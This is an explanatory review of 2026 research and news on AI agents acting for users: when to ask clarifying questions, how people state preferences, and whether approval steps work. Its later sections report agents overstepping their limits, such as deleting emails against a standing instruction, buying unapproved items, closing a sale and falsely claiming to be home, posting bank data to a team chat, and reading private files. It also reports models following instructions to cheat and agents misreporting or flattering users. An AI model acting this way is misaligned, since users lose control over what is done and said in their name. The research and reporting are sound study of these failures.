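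In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two important details from tasks that agents could otherwise do. On 100 tasks that required choosing and using various tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on all of the complete versions, but on only 47 percent of the incomplete ones. That rose to 78 percent when it could question a simulated user. The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent of runs and gained nothing, though it already succeeded on 79 percent without asking.

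*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as email, shopping and payments. In one task, the user wants to email a friend a note about exercise but has two such notes, one with a workout plan and one about motivation. GPT-5.5 completed 12.8 percent of the tasks when the simulated user refused to answer questions and 78.1 percent when it had all the answers from the start. When it had to ask for them, it completed 41.8 percent, by a stricter count that also required it to ask every necessary question. Some agents never noticed that a request was unclear, and others noticed but made up the missing information. Still others asked a vague question, or forgot part of the original request once they had an answer.

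Clarifying questions look less useful in a newer study, *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated people of different ages and backgrounds reworded 74 web tasks. Task completion fell by 36 percent compared with the original wording. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its score on the reworded requests, which went from 0.434 to 0.421. Across all nine models, only 24 percent of the questions concerned something the user had left out.

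The studies differ in what they removed. Pu, Chen and their colleagues took out a detail the task depended on and gave it to the simulated user, so asking the right question was bound to help. In Li and colleagues' study, most of the losses came from requirements that the user had stated and the agent tried but failed to meet. Only 17 percent of the cases in which the score fell were due purely to things the user never mentioned. An agent can get a missing fact by asking, but asking can't ensure that it handles the other facts correctly.

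### The case for guessing

People ask an agent to arrange a lunch so they don't have to think about it. An agent that asks about all seven open points hands most of the work back. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking questions: they interrupt the user, delay the task, and reduce trust when there are too many.

They also found that additional questions helped less. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a real failure, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and its score for partial progress rose by 17 points. When they told it that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 26 points. The extra 142 questions therefore added 9 points, about half the gain from the first 124. A similar tradeoff appeared in iPrefBench when the agent had a separate step for asking questions before it started.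 Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39 to 54 percent, but more than half of its questions were now unnecessary.

Guesses are also often right. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests whether agents that see the user's surroundings through first-person images can pick the right item on a website. In 69 of the 78 successful runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent made its choice while at least two readings of the request were still open, which a success rate alone would not show. The calendar test in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026), by contrast, gives no credit for an invented date or length. This is a good test of whether an agent notices missing details, but a user who wanted a 30-minute meeting will be satisfied if the agent guesses that length.

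A reasonable rule is to ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the chance that the guess is right, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the cost of the question to the user. Suppose the agent is 80 percent sure of the scent Priya likes, and a wrong candle would waste $70 because the shop doesn't take returns. The expected loss is $14, which is worth a short question, provided the user knows the answer. If the agent has no idea whether the user prefers 12:30 or 12:45, it should just pick one.

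An agent can also act and state its assumption. The agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which look things up and write reports, mostly didn't notice when a query was incomplete. When they did, they usually answered under a stated assumption instead of asking. That works well for a report, which the user can send back, but stating the assumption doesn't help if Priya has already read the invitation.

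By this rule, agents are right to guess much of the time, but they guess on the wrong occasions. The loss L had almost no effect on whether agents in UnderSpecBench acted, and agents in AM-Bench asked least about constraints, where a wrong guess can expose private information. Huang and colleagues advise users to state the limits first, then the result they want, then the background. A user who has time to add one sentence to the lunch request should therefore state the spending limit or what Priya mustn't find out, since the agent is more likely to ask about the rest.

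## Can people tell an agent what they want?

Suppose the user does add a spending limit for Priya's present. "Small" would be too vague, and "$40" would rule out a perfect candle that costs $43. Economists who study AI agents see this as part of a general problem, that people can't put everything they want into words.

Ellis and Huang's traveller asked for the cheapest flight and got an extremely long layover. The traveller could have added "no long layovers", but that doesn't say how much extra they would pay to avoid one. If one ticket costs $1,000 with a 20-hour layover and another costs $1,240 with a 4-hour layover, the second is better for anyone who would pay more than $15 to avoid each extra hour in an airport. Few travellers could state their own figure, which probably goes up if the hours fall at night, but most could choose between the two tickets in a few seconds.

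A prompt is what economists call an incomplete contract, an agreement that can't cover every situation. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes the same comparison for training. Developers can't fully specify what they want to reward, so nobody can be sure what the finished model is optimising.

### Saying it or showing it

Stated preferences are what people say they want, and revealed preferences are what their choices imply. Ellis and Huang tested which makes a better instruction for an agent. Their 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, took part online between February and April 2026.

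Each subject first chose between two lotteries 13 times. Some choices were easy, because one lottery was plainly better, and others were hard. The subjects then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their own choices. A bonus could depend on what the agents chose, so the subjects had a reason to write good instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' choices.

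The researchers built two agents for each subject, both on Claude Opus 4.5. One received the subject's first 13 choices and the other received the written prompt. The match rate is the share of the 13 new choices that an agent predicted correctly.

| What the agent had to go on | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two of the subject's easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's written prompt | 71% |
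| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Two past choices worked as well as the prompt when they came from the harder questions, but not when they came from easy questions, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

The three-point gap between choices and prompts is statistically reliable but small, about one extra correct prediction in every 33. With no information about the subject, Claude's own idea of a good lottery already agreed with the subject's 65 percent of the time (first row). The prompt added six points and the choices added nine, which still left both far from a perfect match. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, did no better than 75 percent, so Claude was probably not misreading the choices. People are also somewhat inconsistent from one lottery to the next, which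 limits how well any method can predict them.

Claude's descriptions did nearly as well as the choices, so the information can be put into words, but the subjects didn't find those words. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. The subjects used "highest" and "chance" far more often than Claude did, and Claude used "expected" and "value" more often.

Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Take a choice between $30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $40. Many people take the certain $30. Now divide both chances by four, so that the choice is between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $40. Many of the same people switch to the $40. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, dividing both chances by the same number shouldn't change the preference. The economist Maurice Allais described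 reversals of this kind in 1953. (The dollar amounts here are only for illustration, but the chances come from the experiment.)

Three-quarters of the subjects showed at least one such reversal. Each additional reversal was associated with a 4.1-point drop in the match rate of the agent that had the prompt, but only a 2.6-point drop for the agent that had the choices. For subjects with no reversals, the two agents had about the same match rate. People whose preference for certainty depends on the odds would need an unusually good prompt to explain that, but their choices already reflect it.

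The subjects also chose which of their two agents would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56 percent picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Most picked the agent they believed was better, but those beliefs were often wrong. People who chose the prompt agent thought it predicted them better, when on average it did worse. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found a similar mismatch in group bargaining. Its 243 participants preferred an AI that advised them, though groups gained most when they could delegate to one.

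Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar results, although the subjects had written their prompts for Claude. The two models differed when a subject's prompt and choices pointed to different lotteries, which happened in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, an agent given both the prompt and the choices followed the prompt 67 percent of the time with Claude and 49 percent with GPT-5.4. They suspect that Anthropic's training puts more weight on a user's stated goals, but they didn't test this. If someone says they want a cheap present but has always bought expensive ones, the model's default partly determines which kind the agent buys.

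### One model, many instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested whether agents make people's results more alike by having people write instructions for agents that haggled over a used car. If everyone bargains through the same model, shy and pushy people might be expected to get much the same deal.

The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. The seller could trade it in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between left both better off, so the two sides were dividing $4,000. A price of $21,000, for example, gave the seller $3,000 and the buyer $1,000. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

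Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The researchers then had the agents bargain with other participants' agents, and paid bonuses according to how much of the $4,000 each person's agents won. Another group of people negotiated over the same car with each other, without agents.

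Everyone had the same information and the same goal, to win as much money as possible. Any difference in results therefore had to come from the instructions or from randomness in the model's output, not from one person wanting the car more than another.

The agents' results varied at least as much as those of the human bargainers. According to Imas's slides on the study, a numerical summary of the prompts' wording explained about 63 percent of the variation in outcomes. The participants' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 percent, even though the agents had no access to them. Switching to better models made little difference.

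eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers and uses the study to promote them, gives a few more figures in its summary, *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. It reports 299 participants with agents and 304 without, and attributes 73 percent of the variation to who wrote the instructions. It also reports that the variance of the agents' results was 16.5 percent higher than that of the human bargainers. Variance is in squared units, so the typical spread in dollars was only about 8 percent wider. Imas and colleagues themselves write that the agents' outcomes were "if anything" more dispersed. The safer conclusion is that sharing a model didn't narrow the differences between people.

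One reason may be that people hold back when they negotiate directly with each other. According to eLLMo, about 35 percent of the deals between humans split the $4,000 evenly, compared with 14 percent of those between agents. An agent whose instructions don't mention fairness has less reason to settle for an even split.

The result is compatible with the shopping experiments, in which one model bought the same few products again and again. Every run of those experiments had the same prompt, while each person in the car negotiations supplied a different strategy. Users of one model should therefore get similar results where they leave a choice open and varied results where they give detailed instructions. For example, ten people who ask for "a small gift" may all get the same candle, but they probably wouldn't if each wrote a page about their friend.

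### Is instructing an agent a skill?

Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own goal. They found that people differ considerably in this ability and that personal characteristics partly predict it. According to eLLMo, women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's.

It is less clear whether machine fluency is a single skill. If personal characteristics explain only 17 percent of the variation, some of the rest could come from a lasting talent for writing prompts, and some from a phrase that happened to suit this model and this car. eLLMo also mentions that participants instructed their buyers better than their sellers. To show that the skill is general, a study would have to find the same people doing well at quite different tasks, such as haggling, choosing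 a present and answering email.

The study also distinguishes between not knowing what you want and not knowing how to instruct an agent to get it. A traveller may not know what an hour in an airport is worth to them. The car bargainers knew exactly what they wanted, because the researchers had told them, but many still failed to write instructions that got it. People can be wrong about what an agent does with an instruction. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a report on a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, found that warmer agents tended to get better outcomes. MIT Sloan quotes one of the researchers, Vaccaro, as saying that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. A user may therefore lose money by telling an agent to show no mercy, even though the instruction is clear.

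Imas and colleagues call the risk on the agent's side specification hazard. The prompt leaves gaps, and the user can't inspect what the model is aiming for when it fills them. This differs from the older problem of moral hazard, in which an employee slacks off when nobody is watching. eLLMo gives the example of a selling agent told to get the best deal possible, which the agent might treat as a reason to avoid conflict or close quickly. It could then sell the car and report success, and the owner would never learn that another $1,500 was available.

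Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is evidence against relying too heavily on instructions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would like to buy and sell. Their agents then traded real possessions with one another without human involvement, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees had asked their agents to bargain hard, and others had asked them to be friendly. Asking for hard bargaining didn't get buyers lower prices. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that was because they had named higher asking prices in the interview.

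The model did affect the prices people got. Anthropic ran extra versions of the market in which some people's agents used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The employees gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings, so here too people couldn't tell which agent was serving them better.

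These findings fit with those of Imas and colleagues better than they seem to. The car bargainers wrote a whole strategy and could test it, while Anthropic's employees mostly described a manner, such as tough or friendly, in a short chat. The price the employees asked for did affect the results, so users seem to convey a number to an agent better than an attitude. Neither study is close to ordinary life, though. Imas and colleagues used a single car and a single goal, and Anthropic's study used a few dozen volunteers who work for an AI company.

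### Preferences that users haven't formed yet

In the cases so far, the user had a preference but failed to convey it. Often the user hasn't formed one yet. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying their first hiking boots. They can name a size, a price and a colour, but if they have never heard of lugs (the ridges on the sole), they can't say how deep the lugs should be, and a clarifying question about lug depth would only confuse them.

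The researchers borrow a distinction from the economics of information:

- Search features, such as price, are ones the buyer already has a view on. A question is enough.
- Experience features are ones the buyer can judge only after seeing examples. Many people don't know which necklines they like until they see some.
- Credence features need an explanation first, such as the difference between two kinds of fabric.

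In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody could state a preference for all ten without help. People who asked for help could then state a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after reading an explanation. The features that people found hard to understand differed from person to person, so an agent can't use one fixed list of questions for everybody.

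The researchers then built COSHOP, a test with 300 simulated users shopping for clothes, films or books. Each user is based on a real person's record, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. At the start, the user has views on only a few features. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the user picks one. A language model plays the user, but it can use only the preferences the conversation has brought out so far, so it can't take a fabric into account if the agent never explains it.

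No model got more than 56 percent of the picks right in any category. GPT-5.2 got 56 percent right for clothes but only 21 percent for films and 6 percent for books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94 percent of the time when it had all of the user's preferences from the start, but only 28 percent of the time when it had to learn them through conversation, so searching was not its main difficulty.

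GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions per conversation, but a fifth of the time it was asking the user to confirm something they had already said. No model regularly offered explanations. In a version of the test where users could answer any question, GPT-5.2 averaged 57 percent, about twice its score with users who first had to learn something. AM-Bench's estimates of a clarifying question's benefit assume the user answers fully, so they probably overstate the benefit for a user who doesn't know the answer.

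COSHOP is a strict test because it counts a user as served only if they end up with one particular garment out of more than 37,000, though a real shopper might be happy with hundreds of them. The simulated users also learn exactly as the researchers programmed them to. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the raw scores. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 Mini's descriptions of example items with complete ones, its average score rose from 36 to 46 percent, with no change to the model. Users might get more from a few well-described products than from more questions.

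### Leaving it vague on purpose

The economists' account assumes that users would say what they want if they could, but sometimes users would rather not say. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using die rolls. Participants saw ten rolls and reported each one, earning a cent for every point they reported, so reporting ten sixes earned the maximum of 60 cents.

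In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those with a machine instructed it in one of three ways, and the share who behaved honestly fell as the instructions became less explicit:

| How the participant reported or gave instructions | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
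| Chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People who cheat by writing rules have to enter something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", while those using the dial only have to turn it towards profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes cheating morally easier because people can get the money without telling the machine to lie. A second study with 801 people, in which using the machine was optional, gave nearly the same percentages.

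The 15 percent figure is less dramatic than it looks, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so even a slight nudge towards profit made someone a partial cheat. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the sizes of the reported rolls. The dial controlled a simple algorithm that adjusted the numbers, whereas a language model takes instructions in words. When 390 people wrote instructions, only about a quarter described their own as asking for cheating, and people asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked human agents.

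Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models, the newest from 2024, carried out about 95 percent of such instructions in the die task and about 60 percent in a second task, where cheating meant under-reporting income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's own message deterred the models most reliably, while general reminders about honesty worked less well. Current models may behave differently, but the newer models in the study were not easier to deter than the oldest one.

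Suppose a user writes, "Get me out of Thursday's meeting so I can have lunch with Priya." The agent could tell the organiser that the user has another commitment, or it could invent a dentist's appointment. The user didn't ask for a lie but may be glad of one, and can say afterwards that it was the agent's idea. A clarifying question would help the agent, but it would also take away the vagueness that the user found convenient.

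### Past choices as instructions

If people describe their preferences badly, an agent could learn from what they have done. Muse and ChatGPT's dots already store details about their users, and Ellis and Huang's result suggests that an agent would need very little data. The result also suggests that an agent could write a description of the user's taste from past choices and let the user correct it, since Claude's descriptions did nearly as well as the choices themselves and a person can read them.

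COSHOP, however, gave two models the simulated users' purchase or rating histories, and neither improved significantly. When GPT-4.1 Mini had the history, users shopping for clothes also finished the conversation with views on only 37 percent of the relevant features, down from 54 percent without it. Agents in iPrefBench similarly asked fewer necessary questions when they had more of the user's history.

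The two studies' results probably differ because Ellis and Huang designed their new lotteries to be like the old ones, whereas a history of buying jeans and socks is little help in predicting which neckline someone wants on a sweater. Likewise, the user's record of buying candles for their own bathroom may be no help in choosing something for Priya.

Old choices can also be mistakes, and an agent gets a perfect match rate by repeating whatever the person would have done, mistakes included. Reproducing the Allais reversals serves the user well if they are real preferences, but not if they are errors the user would take back on reflection. Ellis and Huang point out a related problem with temptation. Someone who orders a burger every night but says they want to eat better has given the agent two conflicting instructions, and it isn't obvious that the orders better reflect what they want.

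In the lottery experiment, the subject made every past choice, but an agent's memory also includes choices the agent made. Suppose a user likes Italian, Thai and Indian food equally and leaves the choice of restaurant to the agent. If the model defaults to Italian, the first lunch will be Italian. If the agent then follows the most common entry in its records, every later lunch will be Italian too. After ten lunches, the records will suggest a strong preference for Italian food that the user never expressed.

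Having the agent choose partly at random slows this down but doesn't stop it. For example, if three cuisines start with one point each, every booking adds a point to the cuisine booked, and the agent chooses in proportion to the points, then the first Italian lunch raises the chance of another from one in three to one in two. Because the user accepted the lunch without complaint, the records look like approval, even though the user never expressed a preference.

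Even an accurate record of someone's taste can lead to a bad purchase. An agent in Project Deal bought one employee the same snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but the agent had no information that he didn't need a second one. Likewise, an agent with a record that Priya loved last year's candle should find out whether she has finished it before buying another.

An agent could avoid some of these errors if its memory recorded who made each choice and what the alternatives were. A restaurant the user picked over two others is much stronger evidence of their taste than one the agent picked and the user accepted. The agent could also collect better evidence during the task. Instead of asking "What is your budget?", it could show the user a plain candle for $30 and a nicer one for $45 and ask which they would rather give.

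## How often do agents go beyond what users allowed, and do approval steps prevent it?

A Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint describes two unwelcome surprises that Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, had from the shopping agent Instinct. She left the dinner reservations for a New York trip to the agent, and it booked a table for a night when she had other plans, although it had information about those plans. Another time, she had returned a swimsuit and asked to see alternatives, and the agent bought a bikini that she says she never approved.

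Benning had put the agent in charge of reservations, so the dinner booking was a bad choice but an authorised one. The bikini purchase was unauthorised, regardless of whether it fitted.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. A user asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions but also deletes a few emails. They were only promotions, so she lost nothing, but she had asked only for advice. A test that checked only for harm, or only for the list, would pass this agent.

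### Five incidents and their causes

Something similar but more harmful happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 23 February 2026 she gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to her real inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger, and her instruction to wait was apparently lost when the software condensed the context to make room. The agent started deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

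When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is weak evidence about why the agent broke the rule, because her question had just put the rule back into the context.

Benning says Instinct's approval step didn't cover the bikini purchase because it was made with store credit. Instinct normally sends the user a link to approve any credit card payment, but the shop had refunded her swimsuit as store credit.

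In the third incident, Meta's agent Muse arranged the sale of a second-hand keyboard for Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto who had it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) retells the buyer's side from the Guardian. The buyer, Usman, agreed on a price, received Robb's address, and came to the building that evening with his wife and daughter. When he wrote that he had arrived, Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, because Robb didn't know about the sale, and Usman left after about 20 minutes.

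Reports differ on the price. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes a listing at 15 Canadian dollars, while another article in Mint reports that Muse accepted $600 and mentions an error in the price display. Robb complained of a lowball offer, which would be hard to reconcile with $600 for a Logitech keyboard.

According to Smartmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Robb went through the records with Meta's staff and found that he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked for permission to message buyers. The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered. He had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer. Meta found no breach of his privacy settings and, according to Robb, promised to explain the permission more clearly. On Marketplace, a message can close a deal, reveal an address or assure a stranger that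 someone is at home, so permission to send messages amounted to permission to do all three.

Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco technology company, asked an agent made by Tasklet to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* repeats this New York Times story and adds a comment from Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. A missing instruction would explain the problem just as well, since there is no sign in the report that Heyneman set a budget.

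In the last case, Shane Mac, a chief executive in Nashville, had two Grok Bot agents. "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" worked in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Mint reports that Personal CFO posted his account balances, house-building costs and Netflix charges to a team chat. The agent had confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac later wrote that it had handled an ambiguous instruction badly. He had given it read-only access to the bank, which prevented it from moving money but did not limit where it could send what it read.

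| Incident | Model | Harness | User's instructions or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted emails | Deleted without asking once the rule was gone | Lost the rule when it condensed the context, and didn't enforce approval | Relied on a written instruction |
| Bikini | Bought without an answer | Approval step covered cards but not store credit | Nothing apparent |
| Keyboard sale | Made commitments in Robb's name | One permission covered both messages and deals | Chose "Allow Always" |
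| Davos slot | Treated the price as open | Apparently no approval step that stopped the deal | No known budget, or conflicting instructions |
| Bank balances | Picked the wrong chat | Let an agent with bank data post to a work chat | Gave an ambiguous instruction |

These causes are inferences from what users and companies have told reporters, since outsiders haven't seen the agents' full records. A differently built harness could have prevented all five incidents without any change to the model. Yue's experience suggests that a written instruction is weaker protection. After the keyboard sale, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and the agent replied that it would. If that rule exists only as text in the context, Muse could lose it the way OpenClaw lost Yue's.

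### How often agents overstep in tests

Cases that reach the news can't show how often agents go beyond what users allowed. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, tried to measure this. They collected 44 real cases from social media, news reports, legal documents and research, and developed them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, shopping and office work.

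Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and one or more specific actions that the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. If the agent posts a reply from the user's account, it has overstepped, even if it also finds the right fix.

The agents could always finish without overstepping, and no access control blocked the unauthorised action. They could also contact a simulated user, who answered questions and turned down anything outside the task. Four models did every task once at low and high reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs:

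| | Stayed within what the user allowed | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 74.6% | 17.6% |
| Didn't finish | 6.3% | 1.5% |

The agents therefore overstepped in 19.2 percent of runs (the table's figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). Rates ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Average rates ranged from 15.4 to 23.7 percent between models but only from 18.1 to 19.7 percent between harnesses, so the choice of model mattered more.

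More capable agents were no better at staying within what users allowed. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the share of tasks completed did not correlate with the rate of overstepping. More reasoning didn't help overall, as the rate was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort sometimes explored so long that it ran out of steps. When asked to find a sales target in its workspace, it instead searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file.

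Agents probably go beyond what users authorised much less often on ordinary errands than the 19.2 percent that Zhang and colleagues report, because the tasks were built from cases in which agents had already overstepped, with added pressures meant to tempt them. The data therefore don't support the paper's claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, and they limited tasks to five minutes. An agent that works for hours has more chances to do something nobody asked for. The comparisons between models and settings are more useful than the overall rate.

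Even a much lower rate would matter to a regular user. If someone delegates five ordinary tasks a day to an agent that oversteps in 1 percent of them, the agent will overstep about once every three weeks.

Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. But they didn't assign agents to ask or not, so an agent that is cautious in a given run may be both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep, in which case asking did little to prevent overstepping. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, which real people don't do.

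### The failures people notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at what users themselves complain about. They collected 163,487 posts about agents from eight communities on Reddit, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find those that described a failure in how an agent had handled a task. There were 4,367 such posts. The researchers sorted the complaints in them into 23 kinds of failure, a scheme they call MANDATE:

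| Group of failures | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% |
| Departing from instructions or an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misreporting what the agent did, found or could do | 17.3% |
| Getting the limits of its authority wrong | 15.7% |
| Flattery, false confidence and similar | 6.8% |
| Exposing information | 2.5% |
| Meeting a target while missing its purpose | 1.9% |

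These shares don't measure how common each failure is, because people post about what annoys or alarms them. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each user read short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure, reported whether each one had happened to them, and rated how serious and noticeable it was.

Participants tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Exposure of information was among the most severe, but only 1 of the 14 people who rated it reported experiencing it. Participants considered agents that agree too readily with the user less serious, and 15 of 17 had encountered one. The true number for exposed information could be higher, because people may not know that their agent sent their details to the wrong place, as Mac didn't until an employee told him.

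Participants gave their opinion on what was hardest to notice, but the study didn't test whether they could spot a failure. Their memories were also unreliable. Before seeing any scenarios, only about half could describe a specific failure they had encountered. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, yet 81 percent of those who later read about it said they had experienced it.

The sample also limits how far the study's findings apply to lunches and presents. Most of the Reddit communities centre on programming or on building with AI, 45 percent of the survey's participants were software engineers, and another 32 percent worked in research. Programmers have tools that list every change an agent has made and can reverse it, but a user whose agent has sent Priya the wrong invitation has no equivalent. One participant whose agent had overstepped used such tools to reverse its changes, then redid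 the work by hand and rated the failure as only slightly serious.

### Regretting an email that went well

Sending a message is the clearest case of an action that can't be undone. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people react when an agent does this. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five tasks: looking up a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internships, planning a schedule, and checking which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

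| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 were bothered that the agent had sent it without showing it to them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without their approval.

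Whether the agent overstepped is debatable, because the task was to draft and send the email. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the message but still thought a person should review it first, since they might have wanted to add or leave out something. Zhang and colleagues compare an agent's actions with the instruction, and by that standard this agent did as it was told. The students' reaction suggests that people can give an instruction and still expect a final say before the agent completes the last step.

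Pochampally and colleagues attribute the difference to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else. The assignment had higher stakes, but the students hardly wanted to be asked about it. That explanation is plausible, but in the assignment task the agent only recommended a file, which the student would then have submitted. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so the discomfort may have been partly about its quality. The participants were all students from one department who were new to agents and used a test account.

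A larger survey found people quite willing to let AI handle their communication. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 scenarios in nine areas of life. Each person read one scenario from each area and said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

| | None | A little | A moderate amount | A lot | The entire amount |
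|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 16.0% | 17.7% | 25.6% | 25.8% | 15.0% |

People most often wanted to delegate the whole task in communication (25.3 percent of answers) and travel (21.1 percent). They were most reluctant about mental health and emotional support, where 31.8 percent wanted no AI involvement. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of wanting more automation. Concern about privacy varied by area but did not predict it once the researchers accounted for other factors.

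The survey and the student experiment conflict less than they seem to, because how much of the work an agent should do is a separate question from who gives final approval. One respondent wanted the AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for this arrangement, which they call bounded autonomy, but their figures suggest it is less general. When people described in their own words how the AI should do the task, they explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8 percent of answers, and asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result in 48.0 percent. Some people may have taken approval for granted. Others may not think of it until an agent sends something without their approval, as the students' agent did.

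### From recommending to buying

A purchase has several points at which an agent could stop and check. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, arrange them as a commitment ladder:

1. Recommend: tell the user about a candle.
2. Shortlist: save it with a few others.
3. Cart: put it in the shopping basket.
4. Checkout: start the payment process.
5. Purchase: pay.

At any point, the agent can also look for more information, ask the user a question or stop. The researchers count an agent as committing the user from the third rung up, but almost all the commitments they recorded were at checkout or purchase.

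The researchers argue that how well a product suits the user and how far the agent may go on its own are separate questions. An agent might be sure that Priya would love a certain candle, but it still shouldn't buy it without asking if the sale is final or the seller has no ratings. To test this, the researchers started from cases where everything favoured a purchase and changed one thing at a time. They removed the information that addressed the shopper's main concern, made the sale final, changed the price, or added a warning that stock was low. Fifteen people then played the shopper and chose the most the agent should be allowed to do: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

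Even in the most favourable case, with a suitable, returnable product at a normal price, 37 of 63 answers did not give the agent permission to buy automatically. Most of those 37 were requests for the agent to confirm first.

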